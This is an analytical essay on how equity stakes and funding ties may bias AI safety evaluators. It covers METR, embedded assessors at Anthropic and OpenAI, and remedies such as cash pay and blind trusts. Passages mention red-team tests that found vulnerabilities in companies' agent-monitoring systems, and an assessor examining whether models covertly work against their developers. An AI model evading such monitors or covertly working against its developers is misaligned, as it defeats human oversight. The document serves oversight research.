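The evidence is mixed on whether money defeated safety here, as people often say. The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and didn't mention a dangerous model. Fortune (2026) describes the dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns, and Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the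 pace of development had not caused the dismissal. So the directors weren't acting on a recommendation to halt.

The staff's financial interest is well documented. They owned valuable equity, and investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The claim that this interest motivated them is an inference. Their letter accused the board of incompetence and didn't mention the sale. Toner thought some employees wanted to protect the money they were about to make, while others loved their team or feared for their jobs. She had just lost a fight with them, so she wasn't neutral, but her explanation was fairly generous.

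The episode shows that directors can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to enforce the decision. Employees paid entirely in cash could also have threatened to leave, but they would have had one less reason to. Israel assured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, whose board answers partly to shareholders. That would have reassured investors more than people who hoped a board would stop a dangerous model whatever the consequences.

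#### The board after the restructuring

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair at the time of the restructuring, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but only observed meetings of the company's board. These rules should make a warning more likely to be acted on if it reaches the committee than if only executives see it.

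Bret Taylor chaired OpenAI's board at the time of the restructuring. The other directors included Altman, D'Angelo, the former general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Several had business interests in AI, even if they owned no OpenAI shares. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service agents using models from OpenAI and others. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app sells access to many companies' models, and Ogunlesi's firm invests in data centres. Because OpenAI is private, it does not have to publish what its directors own.

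The foundation also held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and planned to spend the money on causes such as curing diseases. Even if its directors don't gain personally when the shares rise, they have the same charitable reason to avoid a halt as an Anthropic employee who has pledged her stock to charity.

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none in the restructuring. He had a small indirect interest through an investment fund and has owned large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit. Few people would call him indifferent to OpenAI's success. Ambition and status can evidently motivate an executive who doesn't have a large shareholding, so taking away executives' shares would not make them impartial either.

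### Google DeepMind and Meta

Founders control most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. Neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust, in which people without shares elect directors. DeepMind spent years seeking a legal structure that would make it more independent of Google, but the talks ended without one in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

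Working for a diversified parent company reduces the conflict of interest much more for an ordinary evaluator than for a founder. A founder with $200 billion in shares would still lose $2 billion if a halt lowered the share price by only 1%.

Founder control also prevents shareholders from pushing a company towards more caution. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them, according to The Straits Times. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. The activists had wanted to give this risk more attention than the executives did, but they didn't have the votes to insist on it.

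## Outside evaluators and their own financial ties

If nearly everyone with power at an AI company owns its shares, the company could ask people who own none to judge its models. Anthropic already does this for some of its Risk Reports, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. But an outside evaluator can have a conflict of interest without owning any shares:

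- The company may pay her organisation a fee, and could hire someone else next time.
- It may give her free use of its models.
- Her organisation's donors may own its shares.
- She may have kept shares from an earlier job there.
- She may hope to work there one day.
- She may have friends or a spouse on its staff.

Forbidding evaluators to own shares would deal with what they kept from earlier jobs, but not with the rest. The hope of a job alone can be worth a lot. Suppose an evaluator thinks she has a 20% chance of joining the company with an equity grant worth $5 million. If a harsh report would cut that chance to 15%, publishing it costs her $250,000 on average. (The company might also hire her because she was a perceptive critic, in which case the report would help her.)

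### How METR pays for its work

METR, the nonprofit that struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, works closely with several AI companies and publishes a fair amount about its finances. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*.

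METR accepts "significant free tokens", the units in which companies measure the use of their models. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided them. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so the companies are in effect covering some of its running costs. They could withdraw this benefit, although it does not make anyone at METR rich.

Losing access to the models would probably hurt METR more. METR lists 22 assessments, 19 of which it carried out in partnership with companies. The other three examined Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run. If an American company disliked METR's reports, it could stop sharing unreleased models, and METR would have no other way to test them and would lose influence. For people who took the job to have influence, losing it may matter just as much as losing a fee did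 to a Gujarat auditor who upset a plant.

Most of METR's money comes from donations. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR also says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. Anthropic's ban on financial interests among external reviewers also applies when METR reviews a Risk Report.

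This independence makes recruiting harder. Barnes has written that METR has to compete with frontier AI companies for staff. METR advertises base salaries that match those at top AI labs, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer, so by the pay estimate quoted earlier, an evaluator there earns about a third of what she would at a large AI company. Business Standard reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. This difficulty is consistent with Carlsmith's worry about asking safety staff to refuse equity without replacing it, although people with the right skills may simply be scarce.

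### The allegation about Dustin Moskovitz's shares

In mid-September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of having a hidden conflict of interest. He alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. He wanted Congress to investigate. Nearly five million people had viewed his post by the time Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which said Protos had not checked his claims.

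Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). *Forbes* has put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $12 billion at the November listing.

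Moskovitz responded to the allegation by saying that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter considered this beside the point because Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, co-founded Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Karnofsky has since left the organisation.

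The allegation lacks evidence that money from the shares reached METR. METR's published list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose individual donors readers can't identify. The nonprofit that holds the shares is also undisclosed, so outsiders can't confirm the link or rule it out.

Even if the link exists, it would give METR only a weak reason to flatter Anthropic. Suppose a favourable review raised Anthropic's value by 1%. A nonprofit with $12 billion in shares would gain $120 million. If it gave METR 1% of that gain, METR would receive $1.2 million, less than 2% of what it raised in six months. To get that money, METR would have to risk the reputation its other donations depend on. Moskovitz's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a foundation can want its shares to rise for charitable reasons.

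METR's own list contains more direct ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. These ties suggest that it is hard to find rich people who worry about AI and have never invested in it. They don't show what either man owns now, or that either has tried to influence METR.

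Bass's theory is also hard to test. According to Protos, he thinks alarming stories about AI raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, but he also complains that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. If alarming and reassuring publications both count as evidence of the scheme, nothing METR publishes could count against it. The narrower claim that METR treats Anthropic more leniently than Anthropic's competitors is easier to check.

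### Do METR's findings favour the companies?

In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly criticised the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that deals with AI systems automating AI research, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

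METR has been just as willing to look for faults in companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. That test, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

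This record offers little evidence that METR favours Anthropic over OpenAI, though the comparison is rough because METR has reviewed different things at the two companies.

METR could still be biased towards every company that gives it access. Its overall judgements, including those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, have tended to be more reassuring than its criticisms of method. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a recent METR review of Anthropic as questioning the company's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A company can tolerate such a review because it doesn't block the model's deployment, even though it embarrasses the people who wrote the company's report.

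METR may have been right that the models posed little risk, but an evaluator afraid of losing access might publish the same mixture of criticism and reassurance. Readers can't tell which explanation is correct from METR's conclusions alone, but METR publishes enough of its reasoning to make checking it worthwhile. In March, for example, METR (2026) released reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

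### When donors' wealth depends on AI shares

Safety organisations may soon have many more donors with AI shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Employees' gifts could add a great deal, although many staff can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. Much of the money will go to causes such as global health, but some may go to organisations that judge AI companies.

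Suppose a safety organisation has an annual budget of $10 million, 60% of it from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed number of shares a year. If the share price falls by 30%, the organisation loses $1.8 million, nearly a fifth of its budget. A long halt could cause such a fall. The organisation might then have to dismiss evaluators because a company had taken its advice to halt, perhaps just when governments needed more of them. Selling donated shares at once would protect the value of gifts already received, but later gifts would still depend on the share price.

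METR's refusal of donations from AI company staff is a sensible protection, but it doesn't cover their donations to a grantmaker who independently decides to fund METR. Staff may well give to such grantmakers, because choosing charities takes time and expertise.

Some organisations already depend heavily on one donor. *Funders*, a page kept by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after about $3.3 million earlier in the year. The page does not show that this money came from Anthropic shares. But an organisation that receives so much from one donor has reason to care about that donor's wealth, wherever it comes from.

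The head of an animal-welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder. One of the movement's largest funders, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Having many donors helps less if they all own shares in the same company, such as Anthropic, because a fall in the share price would leave them all with less to give.

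### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic started by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

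Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish. This is a serious limitation because the evidence on the danger from these weapons is often the most ambiguous. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review.

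OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below describes their tasks, based on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
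| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who feared for her job might say nothing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

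In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge.

#### Who pays them and what they may own

METR takes no payment, while Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo charges market rates but refuses fees that depend on its findings, and staff with a financial interest must stand aside. This fee arrangement resembles the flat fee in the Gujarat experiment, except that OpenAI still chooses the assessor. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and if Apollo would like to be invited back, it has some reason not to displease OpenAI, even though its fee is fixed.

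Goodfire, a startup, has another kind of tie, because Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round. If that investment influences Goodfire's work at OpenAI at all, it could make Goodfire too harsh on a competitor of one of its owners. Accenture, which is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, also earns consulting fees by helping other companies adopt Claude. A problem with Claude could therefore cost Accenture money even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

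OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before moving from one employer to another. A long enough wait would make the prospect of a job less tempting, especially when the value of new equity grants is rising quickly.

Embedding evaluators may also create personal ties. Six people who spend months in a company's offices will learn things that outsiders miss, but they will also get to know the staff. If Thomas is right that the people around him bias his judgement more than equity does, better access could make evaluators less detached. Rotating them might help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

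None of these arrangements lets evaluators stop a release. Evaluators' main power is to publish, so the terms on redactions and timing matter a great deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what Apollo was unable to examine.

### Who decides what counts as independent

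In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, AI companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. What these commitments require depends largely on how "independent" is defined. For auditors of company accounts, the SEC defines the term in detail, and the companies must accept that definition.

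Under the definition in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than a ban on shares alone. A literal reading might exclude nearly everyone who tests unreleased models, since they all depend on the company for access. Anthropic presumably means something milder, but it both interprets the definition and chooses the evaluators. Experts quoted by Reuters worried about companies choosing their own reviewers.

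A government can impose rules that an AI company can't rewrite. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, is part of the Department of Commerce, so its employees fall under the conflict-of-interest law for federal officials. A researcher who joined it with $2 million in OpenAI shares might be unable to sell them, because OpenAI isn't publicly traded. Unless she got a waiver, the centre would then have to keep her from working on OpenAI's models, the ones she knew best.

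The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department too. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare shareholdings that they could benefit through their official position, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. This gives managers more discretion than the American law does. They could let a junior tester keep a small holding, but they might also be tempted to make an exception for an expert they badly needed.

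Government evaluators don't have to please an AI company to keep their salaries. But they often rely on the companies' cooperation to see a model before its release, and their governments may want a successful AI industry. Selling any shares the evaluators own would not change either of these.

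## Ways to remove or reduce the stake

A company that wanted less biased findings could change how it pays its evaluators, what happens to the shares they already own, or how much room they have to interpret a result. The table compares eight measures that deal with the money or the job, and a company could combine several of them.

| Measure | What changes | What the evaluator may still want | How it can fail |
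|---|---|---|---|
| Cash of equal value | New pay no longer depends on the share price | To keep her job and protect shares she already owns | Colleagues' shares soar and good evaluators leave |
| Scheduled sale into a broad fund | Her wealth leaves the company in steps | A high price until the last sale | A lock-up or a minimum price delays the sales |
| Blind trust | A trustee controls her shares | A high price, while she thinks the trustee still has them | The trustee doesn't or can't sell |
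| Irrevocable donation | She can't gain personally from the shares | More money for her causes | The charity keeps the shares |
| Hedging | Someone else bears the loss if the price falls | A rise in the price, unless the hedge covers that too | The company forbids it, or she hedges too much |
| Recusal | Someone else makes the finding | Her colleagues to reach an all-clear | Everyone qualified owns shares |
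| Fixed-term post | The company can't easily dismiss her | A good job afterwards | She goes back to building models |
| Pay for accuracy | She earns more if later evidence bears her out | Whatever her shares already made her want | Nobody learns whether she was right |

### Cash of equal value

Under pay parity, the company stops giving an evaluator shares and adds their value to her salary. This removes nearly the whole stake for a newcomer who owns no shares yet, but much less of it for an early employee. Suppose an engineer with $20 million in shares moves into evaluation, and the company replaces $567,000 of new equity a year with cash. After a year, her stake is still 97% as large as it would have been with the new shares.

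The $567,000 is two thirds of $850,000, the middle of the 2024 pay estimate quoted earlier. Paying 100 evaluators that much each in cash instead of equity would cost about $57 million a year, compared with the $600 million estimated for 1,000 staff.

AI companies don't publish what their evaluators earn, and pay has probably risen since 2024. If each evaluator now receives $2 million in equity a year, paying 100 of them that amount in cash would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The $200 million would be slightly more than one day's revenue.

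Even that overstates the burden on shareholders. Instead of giving an evaluator $2 million in shares, a company can sell those shares to investors and pay her the proceeds. If the shares sell at that day's price, the existing owners are no worse off than if she had received them.

Replacing equity with cash is harder when shares multiply in value. Suppose that in April 2026 Anthropic had given an evaluator $567,000 in cash and her colleague the same amount in shares at the tender offer price. By the listing in November, the colleague's shares would have been worth about $1.8 million. Earlier grants grew far more: options on $1 million of stock from 2024 were worth about $66 million at the listing price. Matching that gain in cash for 100 evaluators would have cost about $6.6 billion.

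A company shouldn't try to match such gains afterwards. If it promised to top up an evaluator's salary whenever her colleagues' shares rose, her pay would again depend on the share price, and she would have the same conflict of interest even without stock. It could instead pay her a fixed premium, which would be the same whether or not the company halted the model. Paying 50% more than the equity was worth on the day of the grant would raise the 2024 bill from $57 million to $85 million.

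Some people would still prefer shares to cash. Investors were ready to spend as much as $6 billion in the April tender offer, but employees were unwilling to sell that much, the business news site SightsIn Plus reported. A company that paid evaluators in cash would tend to lose the applicants who were most confident in its future. The remaining team might be more sceptical, but the company could lose some very good testers.

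No AI company seems to have announced that it pays its risk evaluators entirely in cash or requires them to sell their shares. This is weak evidence that none does, because companies rarely publish employment contracts. Still, a company that had done either would have good reason to announce it.

The nearest precedent is the symbolic pay of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) reports that he receives $1 a year for advising Musk's company xAI on safety and $12 a year from Scale AI, a data company. He therefore has little salary to protect at either company. But this can't be a model for staff evaluators, because most of them need to earn a living. A symbolic salary also reassures outsiders only if they know what shares the adviser holds.

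### Selling the shares or giving them up

#### Scheduled sale

An evaluator who already has shares in her employer could agree to sell them on fixed dates and put the money into a broad fund. If she sold $20 million of shares and the employer made up 1% of the fund, she would still have $200,000 in the employer's shares. A 30% fall in their price would then cost her $60,000 instead of $6 million.

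A broad fund still contains chip makers, cloud providers and other AI companies. If these made up 30% of the fund and an industry-wide stop cut their value by a third, she would lose about $2 million. A fund that excluded these companies would solve most of this problem, but few ordinary index funds exclude them.

Most Anthropic staff will have to sell their shares through plans that fix a price as well as a date, and the fixed price can preserve a conflict of interest. If an evaluator's plan allows sales only above $100, she keeps her shares whenever the price is lower, so she has a reason to want it higher. To remove that conflict, the plan would have to sell at the market price, and she shouldn't be able to cancel it. Even then, she would have some reason to delay bad news until after a large scheduled sale.

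#### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling the owner what they are. Politicians use these trusts so that they can't favour companies they own. But an evaluator knows what she put into the trust. If she puts in $20 million of her employer's shares and the trustee keeps them, a halt costs her as much as before.

US government ethics rules treat an official as still having an interest in the assets she put into a blind trust until the trustee tells her that they are gone or nearly gone. The trust is therefore useful only after the trustee has sold those assets and bought others. A trustee can't sell shares under a lock-up either, so an Anthropic evaluator would gain little from setting up a trust now. Once the lock-up ends, an order to sell all the shares achieves the same result more cheaply.

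#### Irrevocable donation

An evaluator who irrevocably donates her shares to charity no longer gains personally when the price rises, which should satisfy people who worry about greed. But like the employees who have pledged their stock, she may still want a high price for the charity's sake until it sells the shares.

Anthropic prolongs this dependence on the company by matching gifts with Class N shares instead of cash, according to Pollard. It also works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors recommend grants after giving the money away. If the fund sold the shares at once, the money a donor had already given would no longer depend on the company, but gifts she had promised and not yet made still would.

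#### Hedging

An evaluator could also keep her shares and protect herself against a fall in their price by buying put options, which give her the right to sell at a fixed price. If she held $20 million in shares and bought puts at the current price, a 30% fall would cost her only what she had paid for the options. But if a successful release raised the price by 20%, she would still gain $4 million. To remove that incentive too, she would have to give up the gains, for example through a swap in which a bank takes both the gains and the losses.

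Many listed companies forbid their staff to hedge, and US rules require companies to disclose their hedging policies to shareholders. Lock-up agreements usually prohibit hedging too, since a hedge gives an insider most of the benefit of a sale. These bans are justified because an evaluator who bought puts on more shares than she owned would profit from a halt, and one who bought puts after seeing alarming test results would probably be committing insider trading. A company could arrange hedges for its evaluators on fixed dates, but it could just as well buy their shares instead.

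### Changing the job or the bonus

Recusal works when one person has a conflict of interest that her colleagues don't share, such as a spouse who runs the company, but it works badly when the whole team owns stock. A company could still recuse the evaluators with the most stock from handling the most sensitive findings. A tester who joined last year with $500,000 in shares has a fortieth as much at stake as one with $20 million. The drawback is that the people who joined earliest often know the most about the models.

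A fixed-term post deals with the fear of dismissal. The company might hire an evaluator for four years, pay her in cash and agree not to remove her early except for serious misconduct. If it also ruled out renewal, she wouldn't need to please anyone to stay. As the end of the term approached, though, she would start thinking about her next job, and the most likely employers would be the company and its competitors. A ban on joining either for a year would help, but the company would have to pay her for that year or few people would accept the post.

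#### Paying for accuracy

An AI company could reward accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did, by asking its evaluators for probabilities and paying them according to what happened. A common method, the Brier score, charges a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is p and reports q, her expected penalty is

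p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

The reward for honesty is tiny, however, when the probabilities are small. Suppose she believes there is an 8% chance of danger but reports 4%, which is below the company's 5% limit. Her expected penalty rises by 0.04², or 0.0016. If the company pays a bonus of $100,000 minus $100,000 times the penalty, the false report costs her $160 on average. The evaluator with $20 million in shares could avoid $600,000 in expected losses by making it. The company would need a bonus of about $375 million to outweigh that. Accuracy pay can therefore supplement cash pay but can't make up for a large shareholding. It also doesn't prevent rationalisation, because someone who has sincerely convinced herself that the chance is 4% will expect to earn the most by reporting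 4%.

Many forecasts can't be scored. If the company halts a model, nobody finds out what it would have done, and if a model causes mass deaths, the lost bonus comes too late to matter. Bonuses for accurate forecasts suit questions with quick answers, such as whether outside testers will get the model to complete a dangerous task within three months.

A participant in the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal suggested a more extreme version, in which evaluators would earn nothing until credible evidence proved them right and would then collect a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude good evaluators with no other income, and that people short of money are easier to influence. The same person added that anyone who works without a proper salary is probably getting something else out of the job, and that this may conflict with what the employer wants.

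### Moving existing holdings into cash

A new pay policy would leave evaluators with vested shares, unvested grants and options, and each needs different treatment.

Unvested grants are the easiest to convert. The company could turn each one into a fixed sum of cash, payable on the original vesting dates. It would have to choose a share price for the conversion, and Anthropic's shares traded between about $74 and $111 in the two weeks after the listing. For an evaluator with 100,000 unvested stock units, the choice could change the payment by almost $4 million. An average over several months would be fairer than any single day's price. The company would also need to promise to pay her even if it dismissed her after she recommended a halt. Otherwise, the conversion would remove her stake in the share price but give her a stronger reason to keep her manager happy.

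Tax may be one of the largest costs of selling vested shares, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant. The amount depends on the form of the equity. In the United States, staff generally owe income tax on restricted stock units when they receive the shares, whether or not they sell. Selling immediately therefore adds little or no tax, and a company could reasonably require evaluators to do so. But someone who bought shares years ago for a dollar or two each would owe tax on almost the whole sale price. Unlike federal officials, private-sector employees can't postpone that tax, so the company might have to compensate her. Most of that compensation would cover tax she would have owed later anyway, unless she had planned to give the shares away.

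At Anthropic, an evaluator who wants to get rid of her shares may have to keep most of them until spring 2027, because the restrictions cover gifts as well as sales. Anthropic and the banks that ran its listing could try to agree on an exception for evaluators. If 100 evaluators each had $20 million in shares, they would hold about 24 million shares in total, less than 3% of the number sold in the listing. But evaluators often know things about unreleased models that investors don't, so selling on the open market at short notice could break insider-trading rules. Anthropic could instead buy the shares itself for $2 billion, about 1.5% of its cash and short-term investments, if its lock-up agreements and securities law allowed that.

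Until the shares are gone, the company could give the closest decisions to staff with small holdings or to outside assessors.

### Who would count as an evaluator

Companies would have to say exactly whom a cash policy covers. Job titles are a poor guide, because an engineer may spend three months testing one model, and a manager who never runs a test may rewrite the summary. A better rule would cover anyone who designs a test that a release depends on, decides which results count, or writes or edits the finding. It should also cover anyone who can order an evaluator to change a finding, because otherwise a manager with $50 million in shares could still decide the wording of a finding by testers who are paid in cash.

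The rule could exempt people who comment on a draft but can't change it. At Anthropic, where at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, including them would double or triple the cost and discourage comments.

The stake is harder to remove for staff who evaluate models only temporarily. Someone who moves into evaluation for six months could receive cash instead of shares for that period, but she would still hold her earlier shares, so the company would have to either make her sell them or accept a less experienced team. If she expects a new grant of shares when she returns to her old job, she already has a stake in the future share price. The company could fix the dollar value of that grant in advance and set the number of shares by the price on the day she returns. The grant would then be worth the same on that day whether the company had halted or released the model.

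### Limiting discretion without changing pay

A company that wants to keep paying evaluators in shares can give them fewer chances to favour the company. It could set its rules before testing starts and define the phrases used in findings. If "cannot rule out" always meant a probability above 10%, an evaluator who believed the probability was 15% couldn't choose a softer phrase. Somebody would still have to estimate the probability, though, and new models often behave in ways the rules didn't anticipate.

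The company could also give the same model to two teams that don't see each other's work, and halt if either gives a warning. In the invented example from the discussion of credibility, an evaluator with shares warned about 30% of dangerous models. If two such teams made unrelated mistakes, both would miss 49% of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.7), and at least one would warn about the other 51%. But because both teams would own shares in the same company, they might find the same excuse persuasive. If they always missed the same models, the second team would add nothing. Pairing a team that holds shares with one paid in cash, which warned about 60% of dangerous models, would raise the figure to 72% if their mistakes were unrelated. False alarms would also rise, to roughly 11% of safe models.

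When evaluators disagree about whether a model is safe, the report should include the dissenters' reasons, and dissenters should be able to send those reasons to the board themselves. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* describes a June 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after the internal process had failed.

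Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity doesn't remove the risk of retaliation, because they can still lose their salaries. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

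Suppose an evaluator earns $850,000 in cash, a halt recommendation raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and she would need a year to find similar work. The recommendation would then cost her $42,500 on average. That is far less than the $600,000 in the earlier example, but someone without shares or other savings may fear it more. Companies that switch to cash also need to protect evaluators' jobs, perhaps by requiring a board committee to approve any dismissal and by guaranteeing a year's pay.

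### What the EU code asks for

Few official rules for AI companies address their own evaluators' incentives, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does so briefly. Companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

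Signatories to the code promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for managing serious risks take a balanced approach to them. One of the code's seven examples of signs of such a culture is that staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to "encourage an unbiased assessment". The code doesn't mention shares, and because this is an example and not a separate duty, a company could keep paying evaluators in equity and argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. But a regulator could cite the example when asking a company why it thinks equity is compatible with unbiased work.

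A large company can normally satisfy the code's rules on responsibilities by, among other things, putting risk assessment under a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. That executive isn't responsible for launches but can still have a financial stake in them, since a chief risk officer with $100 million in company stock would qualify. The code is stricter about outside assessors, and counts them as independent only if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management.

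Its other examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about dangerous models. None of the examples expressly mentions people who talk to outside evaluators. Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs for doing so.
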